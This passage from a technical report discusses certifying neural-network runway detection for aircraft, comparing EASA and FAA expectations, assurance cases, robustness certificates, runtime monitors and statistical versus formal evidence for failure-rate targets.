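| Characteristic | Meaning | What a certificate contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | How closely the output agrees with the expected output in the data | A limit on the error for each certified picture and its permitted changes |
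| Behaviour | The output inside the ODD (intended) and outside it (unintended) | Proof for the few abnormal inputs that a formula describes |
| Expected error | A statistical measure of the error in use | Nothing directly |
| Level of confidence | A statistical assessment of how good the output is | Nothing directly |
| Sensitivity | The change in output when the input changes | An upper limit for each certified picture |
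| Data completeness | Coverage of the valid input values by the data | Nothing |

Certificates are a natural source of evidence about sensitivity. In the three-unit network from the earlier worked example, the linear bound proves that changing each pixel by up to 0.1 lowers the margin by at most 0.2. A search can only give a lower bound on the largest drop. For example, a search that tried pixel values of 0.58 and 0.43 would find a drop of 0.15, but that result wouldn't show how much larger the maximum was. An applicant with both numbers knows that the largest drop is between 0.15 and 0.2.

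A detector that always draws the same box has no sensitivity, but it would fail on precision. Proving the earlier neighbourhood requirement addresses both characteristics, because that requirement refers to the correct box.

### Process or finished model

According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA's main reservation about ED-324 is that the draft stresses development processes over evaluation of the deployed model. The FAA has accepted development assurance for conventional software for decades, but the link between process and product is weaker for a neural network. Two training runs with the same data and settings, but different random starting weights, produce different networks, and one may miss a distant runway that the other detects. Even if the process was flawless, its records would be the same for both networks, but each would need its own certificate because a certificate applies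 to one set of weights.

The argument for process requirements is that a verifier cannot tell from the finished model, for example, whether the developer chose the test pictures after seeing the results, or whether anyone looked for haze when collecting data. Certificates cover only a tiny part of the ODD, so most of the confidence in the rest has to come from how the developer gathered, checked and divided the data. The committee could also answer that its draft already requires verification of the trained model, and in its presentation to the FAA it stressed performance and requirements set at system level.

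The FAA seems right about where the decisive evidence lies, and the committee seems right about how much of that evidence depends on data management. The two positions are closer in practice than they sound, because EASA's objectives also cover the behaviour of the trained and the implemented model, and the FAA also asks about data.

EASA worried instead that ED-324 might not be ready in time for the European rules. It wasn't ready when EASA published its first proposal in November 2025. EASA also wants the standard to serve air traffic management as well as aircraft, cover the constituent from end to end, and reflect a wide range of industry practice.

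For the developer of the runway finder, the remaining differences affect how to present a certificate:

| | EASA | FAA |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | General objectives in the concept paper | A proposal for one project |
| Where the parties agree on evidence | Certification Review Item | Issue paper |
| Claim that a certificate supports | The model is stable, and robust to stated effects | Sensitivity stays within a stated limit |
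| Version of the network to analyse | The trained model, with evidence that implementation preserves the property | The deployed model |
| Main supporting evidence | Records of data, training and each transformation | Tests and measurements for the other five characteristics |

The row on the version of the network matters most in practice. A developer who certifies only the trained model in real arithmetic has a good start in Europe but a weak case in the United States. Certifying the converted network, with its quantised weights and an allowance for rounding on the aircraft's processor, would help with both authorities. It would give the FAA a direct statement about sensitivity and show EASA that the implemented model has kept the certified property. Bezzecchi and colleagues advise companies to design components to satisfy the stricter authority on each point, and they want the two authorities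 to use their existing safety agreement to accept each other's findings. Until the authorities do so, the developer may have to defend the same certificate twice, including its limits on noise and its list of images for which robustness was not proved.

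## Arguing that a perception function is safe enough

Certificates, test results and process records support an approval only when the applicant connects them to a statement about safety. Applicants usually do this with an assurance case, a structured argument that links a safety claim to its evidence and states the assumptions. Engineers often draw it as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation, where each claim branches into narrower ones until every branch ends in evidence. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* describes an assurance case for ACAS Xu, the collision avoidance system for drones, that includes formal verification among its evidence.

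### The claim and its supports

Suppose the runway finder shows two pilots their position relative to the runway in clear daylight, and the safety assessment rates a false position without a warning as a major failure condition. A position is false if its error exceeds a limit that safety engineers derive from the landing task. The target for this condition is 10⁻⁵ per flight hour, so for one-hour flights the top claim is that, within the ODD, the system shows a false position without a warning at most once in 100,000 approaches.

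Five subclaims have to hold together:

| Subclaim | Evidence | Assumptions | Role of certificates |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Data:** the training and test pictures cover the ODD in realistic proportions | Counts of pictures per condition, comparison with flight records, label checks | The flight records include every condition that matters; the runway coordinates behind the labels are right | None |
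| **Performance:** on new pictures, large errors are as rare as the safety assessment requires | Results at airports kept out of training, counted per approach | The test approaches are independent and resemble those in service; nobody adjusted the network after seeing the results | None for finding the runway |
| **Robustness:** small disturbances do not turn a correct box into a wrong one | Certificates, measured limits on noise and exposure, searches and tests for rain and glare | Real disturbances stay within the limits; the lens is clean; a box within tolerance is harmless to the later stages | Main evidence, for disturbances that a formula describes |
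| **Implementation:** the code on the aircraft keeps the tested and proved behaviour | A limit on conversion errors, tool qualification, DO-178C records | The model description has only one reading; the verifier is sound; the processor follows the analysed arithmetic | A certified margin can absorb conversion errors |
| **Operation:** the system withholds doubtful positions and the crew responds in time | Monitor tests, simulator trials with pilots, service records | The crew keeps looking outside and uses the function only within the ODD; the monitor and the network do not fail for the same reason | None |

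Most of these assumptions concern flights, cameras and crews, so no analysis of the network can confirm them. Writing them out lets the applicant turn each into a requirement that someone must meet. For example, keeping the lens clean becomes a task in the maintenance manual, and the need for daylight becomes a limitation in the flight manual.

### Putting numbers on the argument

A camera picture consists of a scene, as a perfect camera would record it, plus a disturbance such as noise. If the disturbance lies within the input model and the network has the certified property for that scene, the box is right. A wrong box therefore requires either a disturbance outside the input model or an uncertified scene:

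P(wrong) ≤ P(outside the input model) + P(uncertified) × P(wrong, if uncertified).

The last factor is the error rate on uncertified scenes when the disturbance stays within the model. Suppose 1% of disturbances fall outside the model and the network gets 0.1% of uncertified scenes wrong. The earlier sample had a guaranteed certified accuracy of 88.1%, which leaves 11.9% of scenes uncertified. The total is 0.01 + 0.119 × 0.001, or about 1.01%, nearly all of it from disturbances outside the model.

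| Change | Outside the model | Uncertified | Error rate there | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1% | 11.9% | 0.1% | 1.01% |
| A proof for every scene | 1% | 0% | – | 1.00% |
| A wider input model, with fewer proofs | 0.1% | 40% | 0.1% | 0.14% |
| A monitor that catches 90% of disturbances outside the model | 0.1% | 11.9% | 0.1% | 0.11% |

Even the tiny gain in the second row is possible only if the network makes no errors on those scenes. A tighter proof can certify a scene only if the network was already right about it under every permitted change. The scenes it gets wrong therefore stay in the uncertified group as that group shrinks. If half the group gains proofs, the uncertified share falls to 5.95%, the error rate within it rises to 0.2%, and the product of the two is unchanged.

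Tighter proofs do help a developer who doesn't know the error rate on uncertified scenes and so has to assume that the network gets all of them wrong. That assumption makes the total 12.9%, and each new certificate lowers it. To support the figure of 0.1% with 95% confidence, the developer needs about 3,000 independent uncertified pictures without an error, which means collecting about 25,000 pictures in all. But if those 25,000 come from real flights and the network makes no error on any of them, the developer can use them, without any certificates, to bound the overall error rate at about 0.012%.

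Ordinary testing gives the better estimate for disturbances that occur during test flights, so certificates add evidence only for those that don't, such as interference caused by a rare equipment failure.

The value of 0.1% is also optimistic, because the uncertified group includes every picture that the network gets wrong. In the sample of 1,000 pictures, 80 were not both correct and certified. If the network's box was wrong on ten of those even without a disturbance, the error rate in the group would be 12.5% and the second term about 1.5%. The remedy would be better training data, because no proof can certify a wrong box as correct.

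An approach produces about 800 pictures, so an error rate of 1.01% means about eight wrong boxes per approach. An argument about single pictures therefore falls far short of supporting a rate of one false position in 100,000 approaches.

### Warnings and monitors

The rest of the system has to close that gap. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, report on a joint project that EASA and Daedalean, a Swiss avionics company, ran in 2020 and 2021. Their example is a camera system that detects other aircraft, so it concerns vision but not landing. Their hazard assessment shows how much a warning is worth when another aircraft is on a collision course:

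| Failure | With a pilot | Without a pilot |
|---|---|---|
| No detection, with a warning | Minor | Hazardous |
| No detection, without a warning | Hazardous | Catastrophic |
| False output, with a warning | Minor | Hazardous |
| False output, without a warning | Hazardous | Catastrophic |

With a pilot on board, a reliable warning lowers the severity of a failure by two classes, so the monitor that triggers the warning needs its own certification evidence.

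One kind of monitor checks whether a picture resembles those the developer trained and tested with. Images have too many dimensions for standard statistical tests, so Cima and colleagues reduce each picture to a few quantities, such as brightness, contrast and entropy (here, a measure of texture), for the whole picture or parts of it. A picture is unusual if these quantities fall outside their expected ranges, but some unusual pictures have values within those ranges. Haze around the runway would lower the local contrast and trigger the monitor, but an unfamiliar marking could leave all three quantities unchanged. A dark picture brightened to a normal level would still lack the detail that the camera never recorded. The developer has to estimate how often unusual pictures get past the monitor and include that probability in the first term of the calculation.

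The network's own confidence score is another signal. It can be treated as a probability only if it matches how often the network is correct, so that, for example, about 70% of outputs with 70% confidence are correct. Modern networks often don't meet this condition. A developer can rescale the scores to fit test data, but the fit may not hold for unfamiliar images.

DEM, short for DNN Enable Monitor (a DNN is a deep neural network), checks individual outputs by sampling. Katz, Levy and colleagues (2024), in *DEM*, describe the procedure:

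1. Run the network on the picture and note the label.
2. Make 1,000 randomly altered copies, within a distance chosen in advance for that label.
3. Run the network on the copies and count how many get the same label.
4. Accept the output if the count exceeds a threshold, and otherwise flag it for a person to examine.

Katz and colleagues tested DEM on CIFAR-10 photographs, not aviation images. They used a search program to find harmful changes of up to 1.3 grey levels. On one network, DEM caught 99% of the altered pictures labelled "frog" and accepted 99% of the genuine ones. For "cat", it caught 91% of the altered pictures but accepted only 51% of the genuine ones. The team concludes that the results as a whole do not meet aerospace standards.

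DEM would also be hard to use for a runway finder, because the aircraft's computer would have to run the network about 10,000 times a second and a pilot on final approach has no time to examine flagged pictures. The team removed every picture that the network misclassified in its unaltered form. DEM looks for unstable outputs, so if the network consistently mistakes a taxiway for the runway, it would make the same mistake on the altered copies and DEM would accept it.

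False alarms limit any monitor that examines single pictures. If it wrongly flags one good picture in 1,000, independently of the others, it raises at least one false alarm on 55% of approaches. The system would therefore have to wait for several flags in a row before withholding the position.

### Why a monitor cannot replace assurance of the network

Some engineers would rather assure a monitor that checks the network than assure the network itself. The industry standard ASTM F3269-17 describes this approach for drones. A trusted monitor checks a complex function and switches control to a simple, trusted recovery function when it detects a problem, so in principle nobody has to trust the complex function.

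EASA does not recognise the standard as a means of compliance, and Cima and colleagues give reasons. Recovery may be the hardest part, because a taxiing aircraft can brake, but stopping on an active runway may not be safe. Recognising a dangerous situation may also require a monitor as complex as the function itself. Even a perfect monitor would detect failures without making them rarer. Cima and colleagues conclude that the network, its tracking and its input monitor should together receive a high assurance level, and that an external monitor cannot reduce that level. They leave open whether future work could allow such a monitor some credit.

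For the runway finder, recovering from a false position is easier than recognising one. The system can withhold the position, and the crew can use other guidance or abandon the approach, which pilots train for. To recognise a false position, the monitor needs a second position to compare it with. Satellite navigation can supply one, but if it is always available and accurate enough to check the camera, the camera adds little. If someone jams the satellite signal, the check disappears when the crew most needs the camera.

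### Errors that occur together

Tracking over several pictures removes errors that come and go, but not those with a lasting cause. Suppose 1% of pictures are wrong and the system shows a false position only after five wrong pictures in a row. If errors are independent, the chance of five in a row is 10⁻¹⁰. If one error in ten has a lasting cause, such as a marking that misleads the network throughout an approach, the chance rises to about 0.1%. The system would then show a false position on about one approach in 1,000, when the target is one in 100,000.

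Cima and colleagues explain why both kinds of error occur. At an isolated weak spot, changing one pixel may be enough to correct the output, so the next picture will probably be right. Where training data is sparse or the task is harder, the error will probably recur in the next picture. Standard tracking methods such as the Kalman filter, which blends each new measurement with a prediction from earlier ones, assume that errors are uncorrelated and average out to zero. A good average over the whole ODD can hide regions where errors are correlated and do not average out to zero, so the developer has to examine the regions separately.

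This reduces the value of a certificate in a system with tracking. A certificate rules out weak spots near a picture, but tracking already removes most of the errors they cause. Neither helps when the network keeps putting the box in the same wrong place, and the developer will discover that error only if the test pictures contain the condition that causes it. A certificate is more useful against steady interference on the camera's data link, which could hit a weak spot in picture after picture and cause an error that a certificate can exclude but tracking would not remove.

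Correlated failures also limit the credit for a second sensor. If satellite navigation is wrong on one approach in 100,000 and the camera on one in 1,000, independent failures coincide on one in 100 million. But if both positions pass through a computer that corrupts them on one approach in a million, the pair fails at least 100 times as often as calculated. A second network may disagree with the first on unfamiliar pictures, so disagreement is a useful alarm. But if both networks learned from the same pictures, they may have the same gaps.

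The pilots are not fully independent of the camera either, because haze can hide the runway from both. The hazard assessment for the traffic detector also assumes that the crew stays as alert as it would be without the system. An applicant would have to support that assumption with trials, since pilots may well look outside less once a display shows them traffic.

### Safety nets: storing the known errors

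For some functions, the developer can list every error in advance. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, a study from the German Aerospace Center, does this for two simplified collision avoidance systems that use no images. In each system, a set of networks serves as a compressed copy of a table that gives the advice for each situation. The developers ran the networks on every entry in the table and stored the entries the networks got wrong. In operation, a program checks this list first and uses a network only if the current situation is not on it.

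The networks alone reproduced 99.65% of one table and 97.77% of the other, and adding the stored lists brought agreement to 100%. That guarantee covers only the situations in the tables. The program rounds every real situation to the nearest one in the tables, so the rounding needs its own justification. An earlier version of the method used DeepPoly to prove agreement over continuous regions, with slower exact verifiers for the regions DeepPoly could not settle. Any region without a proof went into the stored list, so a verdict of "unknown" used some memory but did not weaken the safety argument.

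The developer of a runway-detection network has no table of all possible images. The nearest equivalent would be a list of runways and distances at which the network performs poorly or has few certificates, so that the system can withhold its position estimate there. To use the list, the system would need a rough position from another source, and the list would guarantee nothing about the remaining images.

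### What the first applicants used

Bezzecchi and colleagues report that Collins Aerospace's cruise-level adviser, the level D function mentioned earlier, has an approved FAA issue paper. The issue paper records how Collins can show compliance and applies to several FAA equipment standards. The adviser's compact network replaces an algorithm that needs far more computation, so Collins presumably had correct answers to test the network against. Developers of runway-perception networks can get correct answers only from labelled pictures. The evidence Bezzecchi and colleagues list includes test results but no formal proof, though Collins may have produced one.

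The nearest precedent in vision is PilotEye, a three-camera traffic detector from Daedalean and the US manufacturer Avidyne. Avidyne applied to the FAA in December 2021, with parallel certification by EASA (AIN, 2022). The expected approval date has moved several times. Warwick, in *Machine Learning Advances Toward Certification For Cockpit Use*, gave the end of 2024 or early 2025. By June 2025, the product was aiming for level C, had passed through two of four audits and was expected to be certified by the end of that year (AIN, 2025).

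In October 2025, AOPA, the US pilots' association, wrote that no safety-critical AI had yet been certified in civil aviation. According to CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper*, EASA's AI programme manager said that an unnamed AI-based traffic detector might be certified early in 2026. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, from September 2026, mentions no such approval, so it is unclear whether the detector has been certified.

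Robustness proofs do not appear to be central to Daedalean's case. The safety assessment in CoDANN II relies on statistical performance guarantees, input monitoring and tracking. The report's public version omits the fault tree and the assignment of assurance levels. Those parts might explain how Daedalean can aim for level C with a product whose hazardous failure conditions would normally call for level B.

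### A landing argument built on statistics

Xwing, a US company that was developing an autonomous cargo aircraft, published a safety argument for a function much like the runway finder. In *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*, Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023) treat the network as a black box and estimate how often it fails across the ODD. Conventional software turns the runway's corners into a position, tracks them and checks the result against other navigation systems. With this software in place, they rate a missed runway as a major failure, assign the detector level C and allow one failure in 10,000 approaches.

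Durand and colleagues' statistical verifier chooses a distance and a descent angle, generates the matching image in a simulator and runs the network on it. From the successes and failures it fits a simple model of where the network fails, then uses that model to choose the next image. Finally, it weights the predicted failures by how often each condition occurs in service. In the published example, they deliberately stopped after 33 rounds to show what an applicant could do after missing the target, such as using the detector only within two nautical miles of the runway. The estimate at that point, 5.8 failures per 1,000 approaches, is therefore not a measure of the finished system.

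They reject formal verifiers as slow, limited to small networks and mostly concerned with pixel noise. The verifiers and input models described earlier address part of that objection, but the limit on network size still applies to a full-resolution landing camera.

The statistical approach estimates how often the function fails in realistic conditions, which is what the safety assessment requires. Like RoMA, however, it can miss a narrow region of failures between the sampled points, which matters when the target failure rate is one in 10,000. The real test pictures came from only nine flights. If each flight counts as one approach, nine approaches without a failure would establish with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is at most 28%.

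Flight recordings could fill that gap. Supporting a failure rate of one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 approaches without a failure. Xwing's own airline made more than 400 flights a week, enough to record that many approaches in about 75 weeks, so this Level C evidence is expensive but feasible to collect. However, the target is easier to meet than it looks because it covers missed runways but not false positions, which are more dangerous.

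### Proof as primary evidence at levels A and B

At the same 400 flights a week, it would take about 1,400 years to support a hazardous failure rate of 10⁻⁷ per approach. This is the best argument for proof at levels A and B, for which neither EASA nor the standards committee has a process yet. A proof covers every input in its set, however rare, and DO-333 already allows proof as the main evidence for many objectives. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* argues similarly for exhaustive evidence, on the grounds that no finite test set can show correctness over a large input space.

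The opposing argument concerns the first term of the calculation. To claim a failure rate of 10⁻⁷ per approach, an applicant must show that disturbances fall outside the input model even less often than that. If measurement is the only evidence, this takes as many flights as testing the whole function would. The applicant then still has a statistical problem that is no smaller, but it is about the camera and the weather instead of the network.

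The safety argument must account for the probability that an input falls outside the range the proof covers, unless a program can check the inputs. A collision avoidance system receives a few physical quantities, and a simple program can check that each is within that range. The argument then no longer needs the probability, although it still depends on the sensor readings being correct. No program can make the same check on a camera image, because it has no undisturbed image to compare it with. Even if one could, the central claim that the network recognises runways would still depend on tests.

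Proof is therefore a credible primary argument at levels A and B for functions with few inputs and a complete specification, provided that a trusted checker confirms the proofs. It is not yet credible as the primary argument for camera perception. A camera-based landing system at those levels would need a second source of position that fails independently of the camera, and the developer would have to persuade the authority that the second source justifies a lower level for the network.
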